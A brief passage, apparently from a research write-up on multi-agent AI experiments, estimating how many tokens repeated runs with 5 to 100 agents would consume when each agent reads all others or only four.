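Such a measurement would be feasible for small groups. With the message lengths in the token example, 2,000 runs each with 5, 10 and 30 agents would take about 4 billion tokens if every agent reads all the others, and about 900 million if each agent reads four others. Another 2,000 runs with 100 agents would add 40 billion tokens if every agent reads all the others, and 2 billion if each reads four.
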